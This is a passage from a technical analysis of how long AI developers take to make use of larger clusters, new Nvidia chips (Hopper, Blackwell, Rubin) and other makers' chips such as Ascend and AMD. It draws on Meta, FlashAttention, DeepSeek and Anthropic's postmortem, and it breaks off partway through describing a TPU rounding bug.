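Recovery had become slower partly because every chip has to reconnect to the others. Reconnecting took 17 seconds on 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds on 98,000. Si and colleagues explain that some of the set-up work in Nvidia's standard communication library grew with the square of the number of chips. Beyond about 64,000 chips, queues of connection requests also overflowed, and the system dropped connections without reporting an error. Meta rewrote these parts and made one stage of the set-up, creating a group that contains all the chips, up to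 11 times faster.

Meta also changed what happens after a failure. In Llama 3, the data-parallel groups had shared out the storage of the model between them, so no group could continue without the others. In the new design each group of about 8,000 chips holds a complete copy. If one of 12 groups fails, the other 11 continue, and the repaired group later copies the current state from a healthy one. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that this loses three minutes of all the chips' time per failure, followed by seven minutes with 11 groups at work. Effective training time rises to

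(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 ≈ 80%

The 80% is a calculation based on one short test with 98,000 chips. In that test, training stalled for about three minutes after the failure and for another 100 seconds when the group rejoined, nearly five minutes in total. Stalls of that length would give 72%. Meta traced a minute and a half of the stalling to two software problems and later found solutions, but had not repeated the test.

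The failure rate is also doubtful. The 32,000-chip job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, with eight chips to a server, a job on 100,000 chips would stop every 50 minutes rather than every 18. Effective training time would then be 80% with the old method and 93% with the new one. New machines often fail more in their first months because of manufacturing and installation faults, which may explain part of the difference between the two failure rates.

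Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 of its own TPU chips, spread over more than one data centre. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. The job continued without the affected chips after a pause of tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more previously, and ran at about 97% of normal speed during the repair. Over the whole run, the chips spent 93.4% of the time computing. About half of the lost time came from rare cases in which this automatic recovery failed. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) gives 97% for Gemini 1.0, which ran at a smaller scale. The share of time spent computing therefore fell by about four percentage points in the larger job, even though Google had improved its recovery software in between.

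### How much of the work returns at each new scale

Much of the engineering only has to be done once. A company that has written software to find faults, save checkpoints and switch to spare machines can reuse it for the next job. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case in which connecting 2,048 chips took 1,000 seconds, and Meta later connected eight times as many in 17 seconds. Meta has also published the code of its communication library, so other developers can build on it.

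Some of the lost time returns whenever a job is much larger than any before it. The restart method that lost 3% to 5% of the time on 32,000 chips would have lost 20% to 56% on 100,000, depending on which failure rate is right. The queues would not have overflowed on a smaller cluster. Further growth will probably expose more such problems, because any step whose duration rises faster than the number of chips eventually takes up most of the restart.

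Some of the work of tuning the code for speed also has to be redone when a job moves to more chips. ByteDance started both of the jobs it describes in detail with a simple version of the code and improved it while they ran. By the end, utilisation had risen by a factor of 1.25 in the three-month job and 1.58 in the one-month job. If utilisation rose steadily, the longer job lost about nine days compared with running at its final speed throughout, and the shorter one lost five or six. Part of this loss came from new model designs and would have occurred on the old number of chips too. But Wan and colleagues also found that settings chosen in small tests often work poorly at full scale.

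Engineers can do some of the work before the chips arrive. Meta used ordinary processors, which are much easier to obtain, to simulate a job on 100,000 chips. The simulation showed that the groups needed nine seconds to agree on which of them were healthy. Engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds, and the real cluster later matched that figure. But the two problems that lengthened the stalls appeared only on the real chips, and Meta could spare enough chips for just one short test.

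Greater intelligence should shorten this kind of delay more than it shortens construction, because most of the work is writing code and diagnosing faults. An AI could prepare the software while builders were laying cables. It would still need some time on the full cluster to find the last faults, and the cluster would do less useful training during that time.

None of these companies has published how many weeks its engineers needed to adapt to a larger scale, so the loss of useful work is the best available measure. If a developer goes from 32,000 chips at 96% effective training time to 96,000 chips that each run at the same speed while the job is running, the gain depends on the larger job's effective training time. At 44%, it does only about 1.4 times as much training per day as the smaller job, and at 80% it does 2.5 times as much. The extra chips are therefore useful from the start,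 and better software then lets the developer use the rest of their capacity.

Until that software was ready, a developer could run three separate 32,000-chip jobs with the old method and immediately get nearly three times the output. This would suit an AI running many experiments or training several models, but it would not help train one model three times as large in the same time. The lag from adding more of the same chips is hardest to avoid in that case.

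## Moving to the same maker's next chip: from Nvidia's Hopper to Blackwell

Meta trained Llama 3 on H100s, which belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips. The next generation, Blackwell, includes the B200 and the GB200. An H100 can carry out at most 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A B200 can carry out 2,250 trillion, and SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, gives 2,500 trillion for the liquid-cooled GB200, about 2.5 times the H100's peak. These figures were public before the first Blackwell chips shipped, but software that comes close to them took longer, for reasons that the kernels for attention illustrate.

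### How an attention kernel works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The attention kernel multiplies every query by every key, which gives a score for each pair of tokens. A step called the softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to one, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The kernel uses these weights to average the values. A text of 32,000 tokens has about a billion pairs, and doubling its length quadruples that number.

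A simple kernel writes all the scores to the chip's main memory and reads them back for the later steps, which is slow. FlashAttention, which the computer scientist Tri Dao and colleagues developed, instead works through the text in blocks small enough to stay in the fast memory beside the calculating units. The difficulty is that nobody knows the total in the softmax until the last block. The kernel therefore keeps a running maximum *m*, a running total *t* and a running output *o* for each query, and updates them with every block:

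*m*₂ = max(*m*₁, largest new score)

*t*₂ = exp(*m*₁ − *m*₂) × *t*₁ + sum of exp(new score − *m*₂)

*o*₂ = exp(*m*₁ − *m*₂) × *o*₁ + sum of exp(new score − *m*₂) × value

Subtracting the maximum keeps the exponentials from growing too large for the chip's number format. When a block contains a new maximum, the factor exp(*m*₁ − *m*₂) corrects the earlier results. After the last block, *o* divided by *t* equals the simple kernel's answer, apart from rounding.

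Later versions of FlashAttention do the same calculation. They differ in how they divide it among the parts of a particular chip.

### From 35% to 75% of peak on Hopper

FlashAttention-2 used instructions from Ampere, the generation before Hopper. It ran on the H100 without changes but reached only about 35% of the chip's peak, while well-tuned programs for plain matrix multiplication reached 80% to 90% (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024, *FlashAttention-3*).

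Calculating exponentials caused part of the gap. An H100 can do 989 trillion matrix operations per second but only 3.9 trillion exponentials. In a typical case, attention needs 512 matrix operations for each exponential, and the chip does matrix operations about 256 times as fast, so the exponentials take half as long as the matrix work. FlashAttention-2 did the two in turn. Hopper's new instructions let a program start a matrix multiplication and do other work while it runs, so FlashAttention-3 uses two groups of threads that alternate, one calculating exponentials while the other multiplies. In one test, this change alone raised the speed from 570 trillion operations per second to between 620 and 640 trillion. With further overlap within each group, the kernel reached 740 trillion, or 75% of peak, in July 2024.

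### A new bottleneck on Blackwell

Blackwell doubled the speed of the matrix units but left the exponential units unchanged. Each core of a Blackwell chip does 8,192 matrix operations per clock cycle, up from 4,096 on Hopper, but still calculates 16 exponentials. The table uses these speeds to compare the times for a block of 128 queries and 128 keys, which needs about 8.4 million matrix operations and 16,384 exponentials. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) gives the Blackwell times, and the Hopper times follow from the same formula.

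| Clock cycles per block | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Exponentials | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Both, one after the other | 3,072 | 2,048 |
| Both, fully overlapped | 2,048 | 1,024 |

If the matrix units were twice as fast, a kernel that does the two operations one after the other would run only 1.5 times as fast. A kernel that overlaps them fully would run twice as fast, but only if neither unit were ever idle.

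FlashAttention-3, the kernel that experts had tuned most closely to Hopper, could not run on the B200 because Nvidia had replaced the matrix instruction it relied on. Programs in a general framework kept working, since the framework could substitute other kernels.

In FlashAttention-4, Zadouri and colleagues redesigned the attention software for Blackwell. It calculates 10% to 25% of the exponentials with a polynomial, on units that would otherwise be mostly idle. It also skips the correction of earlier results unless the maximum has risen enough to matter, which is safe because the final division removes the difference. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the model. The bottleneck there is each core's fast memory, which needs 3,328 cycles per block, while the matrix units need 2,560. Blackwell lets two cores share a multiplication so that each loads only half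 of one input, which cuts the memory time to 2,688 cycles.

The result was 1,613 trillion operations per second on a B200, or 71% of the chip's peak. Nvidia has since doubled the speed of the exponential units in the B300 and GB300, later versions of Blackwell, so part of this work will matter less on those chips.

### How long users waited for a fast kernel

The wait on Hopper depends on when the H100 came into wide use. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, imply January 2023 in one passage and May 2023 in another. Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and Google Cloud were offering Blackwell GB200 machines by June 2025 (Constellation Research, *Nvidia releases MLPerf Training results as it ramps AI factories*). *FlashAttention-4*, a blog post that accompanies the paper, dates the first release of the code to eight months before the post. If the post appeared with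 the paper in March 2026, that release was in about July 2025.

| | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the count | Mass deployment, January or May 2023 | Available from cloud companies by June 2025 |
| Previous FlashAttention on the new chip | 35% of peak | Did not run |
| Redesigned kernel | July 2024, 75% of peak | First code about July 2025; 71% of peak reported in March 2026 |
| Wait | 14 to 18 months | At least 1 month for the first code and 9 for the reported speed |

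The first shipments came before these starting points, so the waits measured from first shipment were longer. The Blackwell figures are minimums, and they don't show whether the second redesign went faster than the first.

Most users did not have to wait that long for a usable kernel, because Nvidia supplies its own in its cuDNN library. By July 2024 cuDNN already used Hopper's new instructions. FlashAttention-3 was faster than cuDNN on long texts with 16-bit numbers, but only competitive with it when using 8-bit numbers. cuDNN had a fast attention kernel early on Blackwell, according to PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4*. Zadouri and colleagues found their kernel, FlashAttention-4, 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN 9.13. If that ratio also holds at the highest speed they measured, cuDNN reached about 55% to 65% of the chip's peak speed. They then worked with Nvidia to put their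 techniques into cuDNN, and newer versions are about as fast as FlashAttention-4.

Researchers who invent new forms of attention were worse off, because a library covers only the standard forms. They can write their own version in Triton, a language whose compiler produces the detailed instructions, but FlashAttention-4 was 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast as Triton code on the B200. That would put Triton at roughly 600 to 770 trillion operations per second, about what FlashAttention-3 had already achieved on an H100. PyTorch's FlexAttention, a tool for building new forms of attention, originally ran at about 80% of FlashAttention-3's speed on Hopper. On Blackwell the gap became so large that PyTorch's engineers joined the FlashAttention-4 project and rebuilt FlexAttention on top of FlashAttention-4, which made the tool 1.2 to 3.2 times as fast. An AI redesigning its own architecture would often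 be in the same position as these researchers.

Tuning for 16-bit numbers now brings smaller gains. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, draft of September 2026) improved on FlashAttention-4's speed by an average of 7.3%, but was 1.5% slower in one common case. Blackwell's highest advertised speeds, however, are for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, and training attention in those formats still requires new designs. *FLAMIA* (2026) explains one obstacle. The chip needs a shared scale factor for each small group of numbers, and the groups have to run along the direction in which it adds up the products. Each of the six inputs takes part in two multiplications that add in different directions, so the usual method makes two versions of every input, which can take a substantial share of the time. *FLAMIA* proposes using one version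 for both multiplications, but it dates from November 2026, at least 17 months after cloud companies began offering the GB200.

### The GB200 rack

Besides fast kernels, a customer needs a building that can cool the new chips. Nvidia sells the GB200 in a rack, the NVL72, in which copper connections directly link 72 chips. An H100 server contains eight chips. Patel and Nishball give a power draw of 1,200 watts for each GB200 and 700 for each H100, so the chips in one NVL72 rack draw about 86 kilowatts at full load. According to SemiAnalysis, liquid cooling allows the chips to run at this power. A building with only air cooling therefore needs new pipes and pumps before it can take the racks.

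On 20 August 2025 Patel and Nishball wrote that the copper panel connecting the chips was still not very reliable, even after long test runs, and that operators complained about poor tools for locating its faults. No one, including the most advanced AI companies, had yet done a large training run on the racks. Leading developers were still training on H100s, the similar H200 and Google's TPUs. Patel and Nishball thought that Blackwell was taking only slightly longer to become useful than earlier generations had, and expected considerable improvement by the end of the year.

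If they were right, the first large run on GB200 racks began at least two months after cloud companies made them generally available. The exact date is uncertain. Colossus 2 had its first 110,000 GB200s running by October 2025, but they may not all have been working on one job. In June 2026 NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* named Midjourney, which had trained version 8 of its image model on a Blackwell cluster, and Cohere, which had trained three times as fast on GB200 racks. It did not give the size of those runs, and a vendor has good reason to choose its most satisfied customers.

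### Faster training on unchanged machines

MLPerf Training is an industry benchmark that measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a set quality. Companies submit new results in every round, so comparing results from the same hardware across rounds can show how much the software has improved.

In round 5.0, in June 2025, NVIDIA completed the Llama 3.1 405B test in 269 minutes on 512 Hopper chips and in 121 minutes on 512 GB200s, so Blackwell was 2.2 times as fast. Two months later, Patel and Nishball wrote that nobody could use the racks for a large run. Both can be true, because a two-hour test on 512 chips measures speed, while a long run on many thousands of chips also depends on how often connections fail.

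In the next round, Nvidia reported up to 1.4 times its earlier speed on the same racks at a similar scale, or 3.2 times the speed of Hopper. Part of the gain came from switching from 8-bit numbers to a 4-bit format that Blackwell supports directly. Four-bit arithmetic is faster but less precise, and Nvidia had to develop new training methods for it. The hardware had supported the format from the start, so the delay was in the software.

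A comparison from Lambda, a cloud company, leaves less room for such changes. Its GB300 rack trained the smaller Llama 3.1 8B in 14.25 minutes in round 5.1 and in 11.59 minutes in round 6.0, which is 1.23 times as fast. According to NVIDIA, round 6.0, in June 2026, also included a time of 7.07 minutes for Llama 3.1 405B on 8,192 GB200s. The difference between that time and the 121 minutes can't be treated as a software gain, because the 7.07-minute run used sixteen times as many chips.

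The H100 has the longest record. Patel and Nishball compared successive versions of Nvidia's software on 128 H100s training the same model. In the 16-bit format, utilisation rose from 34% in January 2024 to 54% in December, when the chip had been in mass use for 19 months to two years. With 8-bit numbers, it rose from 29.5% to 39.5%. On another model, Llama 3 8B, performance improved only slightly between November 2024 and April 2025, which suggests that most of the easy gains had already been made.

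If the 16-bit figure rose steadily over 2024, it averaged 44%, and the chips did 81% of the work they would have done at 54% all year. The shortfall is the same as leaving them idle for almost ten weeks. This calculation omits 2023, when the software was probably worse.

### First useful work and full efficiency

The integration lag is therefore hard to express as one number, because a new chip may do more work than the old one as soon as it runs but still take a year or two to approach its best performance.

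Suppose the old chip has a peak of 1,000 units of work per day and a utilisation of 40%, so that it does 400. The new chip has 2.5 times the peak, but because its software is poor it starts at 20%, half its predecessor's utilisation. It does

2,500 × 20% = 500

units per day, 1.25 times as much as the old chip on its first day. It would match the old chip at a utilisation of just 16%. If its utilisation then rises steadily to 40% over a year, it averages 30% and does three quarters of the work it would have done at 40% throughout. The owner loses the equivalent of three months of full-speed work, even though the new chip is ahead of the old one all year.

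This comparison assumes that a developer can get the same number of either chip. Patel and Nishball put the total cost of a GB200, including electricity and networking, at about 1.6 times that of an H100, and its chip draws about 1.7 times the power. In the example, the new chip would do more work per dollar than the old one only once its utilisation passed about 26%, after more than three months, and more work per watt only above about 27%, after four and a half months. A company limited by money or electricity would therefore wait longer to benefit than one limited by the number of chips it can buy. Either company can keep its old chips running in the meantime.

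In the benchmark, Blackwell started better than this example. The GB200 was 2.2 times as fast as Hopper and had 2.5 times the peak performance, so its utilisation was already 88% of Hopper's, if the ratio of peaks is the same in the 8-bit format that both submissions used. By then Nvidia's engineers had spent more than two years improving the software for Hopper, and much of it carried over to Blackwell.

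One slow kernel can still remove a good part of the gain. Suppose attention takes a fifth of the training time on the old chip. On the new one, everything else runs 2.5 times as fast, but attention runs no faster than before, which is roughly what Triton achieved on Blackwell. Training then takes

0.8 / 2.5 + 0.2 = 0.52

of the old time, so the new chip is 1.9 times as fast instead of 2.5. Attention now takes 38% of the time, so an engineer has much more to gain by improving it.

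In a self-improvement loop, this kind of delay makes the first months with each new chip generation less productive but does not stop the work. Long training runs are the exception, because a developer who wanted one very large run had to use older chips until the new racks were reliable enough, however fast the new chips were in a two-hour test.

A more capable AI could probably shorten the software part a great deal, since many of the tests for a new kernel need only one or two chips. Better tools have already sped up this work. Compiling one kernel took 55 seconds for FlashAttention-3 and 2.5 seconds for FlashAttention-4, and Zadouri and colleagues say that people with only a few months' experience of programming such chips can now add useful extensions. AI has also begun to do some of the work. *AVO (2026)*, for example, describes an automated search for better attention kernels on Blackwell.

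The tests on whole clusters are harder to speed up. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records* reports that Nvidia simulated more than 250,000 configurations and used about 1.4 million chip-hours on trials to find 38 major improvements. Those trials would occupy 8,192 chips for about a week, or 512 chips for almost four months. A better engineer might need fewer trials, but each one would still take machine time. The article also reports that Nvidia improved the GB200's efficiency fourfold. If efficiency here means utilisation, it must have started below 25%, so the size of the gain may reflect weak early software as much as later improvements.

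Greater intelligence would help least with the copper connections. Better diagnostic software could find a faulty one sooner, but someone would still have to replace it, and changing how manufacturers build and test the racks takes time.

### The next step: Vera Rubin

Blackwell's successor is Vera Rubin, which combines a new AI chip, Rubin, with a new general-purpose processor, Vera. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers*, Nvidia sent customers the first samples in February 2026 so that they could prepare their software and machines. Production shipments began in August, so customers with samples had about six months to find and fix problems before the chips arrived in quantity. Any problems they fixed in that time would not add to the delay after delivery.

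Nvidia also changed less of the machine. The main rack again holds 72 chips, and NVIDIA (2026) describes it as the third generation of the same rack family. Colette Kress, the company's chief financial officer, said in February that trays without internal cables would make the new rack more reliable and easier to repair than Blackwell. Both choices address the kind of problems that delayed the GB200, although Kress was making a forecast about her own company's product.

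Sales have grown quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* reported Nvidia's August forecast for the quarter ending 25 October. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that sales for that quarter were nearly $20 billion and that racks are running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud. Kress called it the fastest rollout in Nvidia's history.

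These figures count machines that Nvidia has sold and customers have switched on. GB200 racks were also available from several cloud companies in the summer of 2025, when nobody could yet use them for a large training run. The date of the first large training run on Rubin and the utilisation it achieves will be a better test.

A later change of rack may take longer. *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, July 2026) reported rumours that Nvidia had postponed Kyber, a rack for 144 chips, from 2027 to 2028. Nvidia said its plans were intact. Jensen Huang, then chief executive, promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin but did not address the rumoured delay.

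## Switching to another maker's chips: DeepSeek and Huawei's Ascend

A customer that moves from Nvidia to another maker has to replace much of the software that its own code runs on. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly tried to switch to Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025, then went back to Nvidia to train its next model. But the move is possible. Huawei has trained large models on Ascend, the American company Zyphra has trained on AMD's chips, and Anthropic runs its Claude models on chips from three makers.

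### What ties software to one maker

CUDA is Nvidia's language for programming its chips, and engineers also use the name for the libraries and tools around it. Researchers seldom write CUDA themselves and usually work in the framework PyTorch, which calls ready-made kernels. A model's own code may therefore contain little that is specific to Nvidia, even though almost all the software beneath it is.

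Huawei's counterpart to CUDA is CANN. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) lists its parts: a runtime that starts programs on the chip, a library of kernels, a compiler, and a library called HCCL that moves data between chips, as Nvidia's NCCL does. An adapter passes PyTorch's operations to CANN.

If CANN has a good kernel for an operation, the researcher hardly has to change anything. Otherwise, someone has to write one for the chip. According to *ENEC* (2026), an Ascend core has one unit for multiplying matrices and two for simpler work on lists of numbers, and the 910B2 chip has 24 such cores. A program has to load data into a small buffer (192 kilobytes, for example) before the simpler units can use it. So a kernel that divides its work to fit Nvidia's cores and memory has to be redesigned for Ascend.

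Number formats also tie a model to particular chips. DeepSeek's V4 models store most of their parameters as 4-bit numbers and most of the rest as 8-bit numbers. A chip that cannot calculate in those formats has to convert the numbers first, which takes time and can alter the results.

The software that serves a finished model to customers also makes switching harder. Many companies use a free program called vLLM. The Ascend version is a separate project that replaces large parts of the original, and it has only some of the features of the CUDA version. Debugging tools matter too, because engineers who are new to a chip don't yet know which of its error messages are reliable.

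### From code that runs to code that is stable

The first step in a port is getting the code to run. *PanguMotion* (2026) describes a small example, a model that predicts how traffic will move around self-driving cars. The engineers selected Ascend in the framework's settings and installed the Ascend versions of several software packages. Two attention functions ran only on GPUs, so the engineers replaced them with standard attention. One of these functions had compared each item only with its neighbours. Standard attention compares each item with all the others, so the port changed the model as well as the code. The new model was about as fast as the old one, but losing a special form of attention could make a large language model much slower.

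Next, the code has to give the right numbers. Chips round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the sum. In the 16-bit format that is most common in AI, the numbers just above 256 go up in steps of two, and 256 + 1 rounds back to 256:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258

Two chips that add in different orders can therefore both work correctly and still give different results. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes making new kernels add in a fixed order so that they could match hand-written CUDA versions to the last bit. Engineers can rarely expect such a match between two makers' chips, so they have to decide how large a difference to accept. A real bug may cause a difference small enough to pass. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes porting the smaller V4 model to an older AMD chip, and treats recovering correct output as a separate job from making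 the model fast.

Speed often requires redesigning the kernels that matter most. V4 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each token passes through only a few of many small networks, called experts. Each layer of V4-Pro, the larger version, has 384 experts to choose from and uses six for each token. The experts sit on different chips, so data have to travel to them and back. DeepSeek wrote a kernel in which some experts calculate while data for the next ones are on their way. The calculation takes long enough to hide the travel time if

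*C* / *B* ≤ 6*hd* / 3*h* = 2*d*

where *C* is the chip's speed in operations per second, *B* is the speed of its links in bytes per second, *h* is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token, and *d* is the width of an expert. In V4-Pro *d* is 3,072, so the limit is 6,144 operations per byte. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second then needs links of about 163 gigabytes per second. With slower links its calculating units have to wait, however good the kernel is.

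DeepSeek tested this method on both Nvidia and Ascend chips and reports that ordinary inference (running a finished model) was 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with strong alternatives. But it published only the CUDA version of the kernel, so other companies that use Ascend would have to write their own.

Finally, the code has to keep working on thousands of chips for weeks. The failures that interrupted Llama 3's training every three hours happened on chips that Meta's engineers knew well. On an unfamiliar chip, engineers have to deal with such failures using new tools and no record of what usually goes wrong.

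### The attempt to train R2

After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Chinese authorities encouraged it to use Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's, according to three people who spoke to the Financial Times. Olcott and Wu (2025), in *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei’s chips*, reported on 14 August that DeepSeek had persistent technical problems training its next model, R2, on Ascend. It switched to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. One person with knowledge of the situation said the training problems were the main reason R2's launch was delayed.

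Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but the team still could not complete a successful training run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, which summarises the newspaper's report. Another summary, SemiWiki's *Difficulties training the start-up's latest model with Huawei's Ascend chips*, gives May as the original launch date and lists unstable operation, slower connections between chips and inferior software as weaknesses of Huawei's chips compared with Nvidia's.

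Going by these dates, the launch was already about three months late by mid-August. The attempt began after R1's release, so it lasted seven months at most. DeepSeek never got the chips to do the training it wanted them for, so the integration lag for training was longer than the attempt.

This evidence is moderately good. Three sources told the newspaper about the training problems, though only one linked them to the delay, and the account fits what DeepSeek did later. But the sources are anonymous, and the other articles add no independent support because they repeat the same report. It is also unclear how many chips DeepSeek used, and whether its runs crashed, gave wrong results or were too slow.

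### Which chips trained V4

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. It pre-trained V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. Pre-training is the long first run, in which a model learns from general text. It takes about six operations per token for each parameter the model uses, and V4-Pro uses 49 billion for each token, so the run took roughly

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations

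or about a quarter of what Meta planned for Llama 3.

*DeepSeek-V4* doesn't name the chips used for training in its sections on infrastructure and pre-training. Those sections mention Ascend only as one of two platforms on which DeepSeek tested its mixture-of-experts kernel. Several details suggest that DeepSeek trained the model on Nvidia chips. It checked new kernels against CUDA versions, used a feature of Nvidia's recent chips in one of its attention kernels, and built its training software on that of an earlier model, V3. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. These details aren't conclusive, because a company can maintain separate versions of its software for different chips.

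Press reports disagree about which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend to train the model, and Tom's Hardware also described V4 as trained on Ascend. Two months before the release, Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) quoted a senior American official as saying that DeepSeek had trained its coming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. This claim needs some caution too, because the official would not say how the government got the information, and the United States was then accusing DeepSeek of possibly breaching its export rules.

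In November, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend mainly for inference and that training V5 on it would be a further step. This makes it less likely that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Ascend, since training V5 there would then hardly be new. DeepSeek probably did most or all of V4's pre-training on Nvidia chips, but this is unconfirmed.

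The evidence for inference is much better. Chow and Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that Huawei's engineers showed V4 running on their newest chips within hours of its release. TrendForce lists several other Chinese chipmakers that supported V4 on the same day, and writes that makers other than Nvidia had typically needed months to support a new model. But Huawei had reportedly received an early copy several weeks before the release, so its engineers did the work in advance.

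A chip may also run a new model on the first day without running it well. SemiAnalysis tested V4 over its first 43 days and found that AMD's software performed poorly at first but improved greatly within a month. One of Nvidia's own serving programs did not work well with V4 either, and SemiAnalysis had to correct part of the program's code. Some of the work that follows a change of chips is therefore due to the new model design, and Nvidia's customers have to wait for it too.

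Some training on Ascend has succeeded since. In June 2026 a team led by Huawei claimed to have post-trained V4-Pro on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, adjusting all of the model's parameters. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, attributes the figure of 1,000 chips to the Shenzhen government, which has an interest in Huawei's success. Post-training refines an existing model and usually takes far less computing than pre-training. The result suggests that Ascend can now carry out V4's training calculations, but it is little evidence of whether Ascend could sustain a long run on many thousands of chips. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, wrote that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

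DeepSeek plans to train V5 mainly on the newer Ascend 950, possibly in 2027, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026). If it does so in 2027, DeepSeek's first successful pre-training on Ascend would come at least 16 months after the Financial Times reported the failure. That wait would include the time Huawei needed to develop a better chip.

### Huawei's Pangu models and Zyphra's ZAYA1

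Huawei's own results show that its Ascend chips could train a large model while DeepSeek was having trouble with them. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (May 2025) reports training a mixture-of-experts model on about 6,000 Ascend chips, with 30% utilisation and performance comparable to R1's.

Meta reached 41% with Llama 3. At equal peak speed, a run at 30% takes 1.37 times as long as one at 41%. A run that would take 58 days at 40% takes 77 days at 30%. The comparison is a little unfair to Huawei, since a mixture-of-experts model has to send more data between chips than Llama 3 did. The 19 extra days are a small delay compared with months of failed attempts, so DeepSeek could probably have accepted 30% if the runs had finished.

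Huawei had two advantages. Its engineers could ask their own colleagues to explain the chip or fix the compiler, and they designed the model to fit the hardware. They simulated many combinations of model settings to find one that would run well on Ascend, which avoided expensive experiments. A customer whose model was designed on Nvidia chips may have to redesign it or accept a lower speed. Huawei's engineers in DeepSeek's office could share what they knew, but this was apparently not enough.

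The next Pangu model needed less new work. According to *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), Huawei adapted the improvements it had developed for Pangu Ultra, and they raised utilisation by a relative 35% (for example, from 20% to 27%). The new model was smaller, so Huawei could drop two memory-saving techniques, but it still had to choose again how to divide the model among the chips.

Zyphra moved to AMD, whose counterpart to CUDA is called ROCm. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes how the company trained its ZAYA1 base model on 12 trillion tokens, using AMD's MI300X chips and network hardware. Zyphra measured the network's speed for each common communication pattern, worked out which model dimensions suited the chip, wrote its own kernels for several steps, and built a system for recovering from failures. It reports "competitive throughput" and concludes that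 the hardware is ready for training at the scale of the leading models.

That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Zyphra's next model, ZAYA1-8B, has 8 billion parameters and uses 0.7 billion of them for each token. If the base model was about the same size, its training took roughly 5 × 10²² operations, about 1/190 of what V4-Pro's took. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) is more careful, leaving much larger models and other ways of dividing a model among chips to future work. Zyphra trained ZAYA1-8B on the same combination of chips and network, so it did not have to start again.

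| Developer and model | Chips | Work | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, R2 | Ascend | Training, for at most seven months | No successful run |
| Huawei, Pangu Ultra MoE | About 6,000 Ascend | Training | 30% utilisation |
| Zyphra, ZAYA1 base | AMD MI300X | Training on 12 trillion tokens | Throughput described as competitive |
| Huawei-led team, V4-Pro | 1,000 Ascend 910C | Post-training | Completed |
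| Anthropic, Claude | Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs, Amazon Trainium | Serving millions of users | In regular use, with the faults described below |

None of these developers is known to have published how many engineers worked on its port, or for how long. The successes show that a port can be done, but not how many months it typically takes.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

A company that has finished a port still has to keep it working correctly. Anthropic serves Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and wants answers of the same quality from each. In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude's answers had worsened. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three bugs, two of which affected only TPUs.

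The bug that did not depend on the type of chip sent some requests to servers meant for very long texts. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August.

On 25 August Anthropic introduced a faulty setting on its TPU servers. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English question might get an answer containing Thai characters. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

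The remaining bug had a longer history. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the serving program picks one of the most likely. On TPUs, these probabilities are spread over several chips, which have to produce the same ranking. Anthropic's program calculated the probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but Google's compiler, XLA, converted some steps to 32 bits because the TPU handles those steps faster that way. In the 16-bit format, 0.3000 and 0.3005 both round to about 0.3008, while in 32 bits 0.3005 is still larger. Two steps could therefore rank different tokens first, and sometimes the program dropped the most likely token from the candidates.

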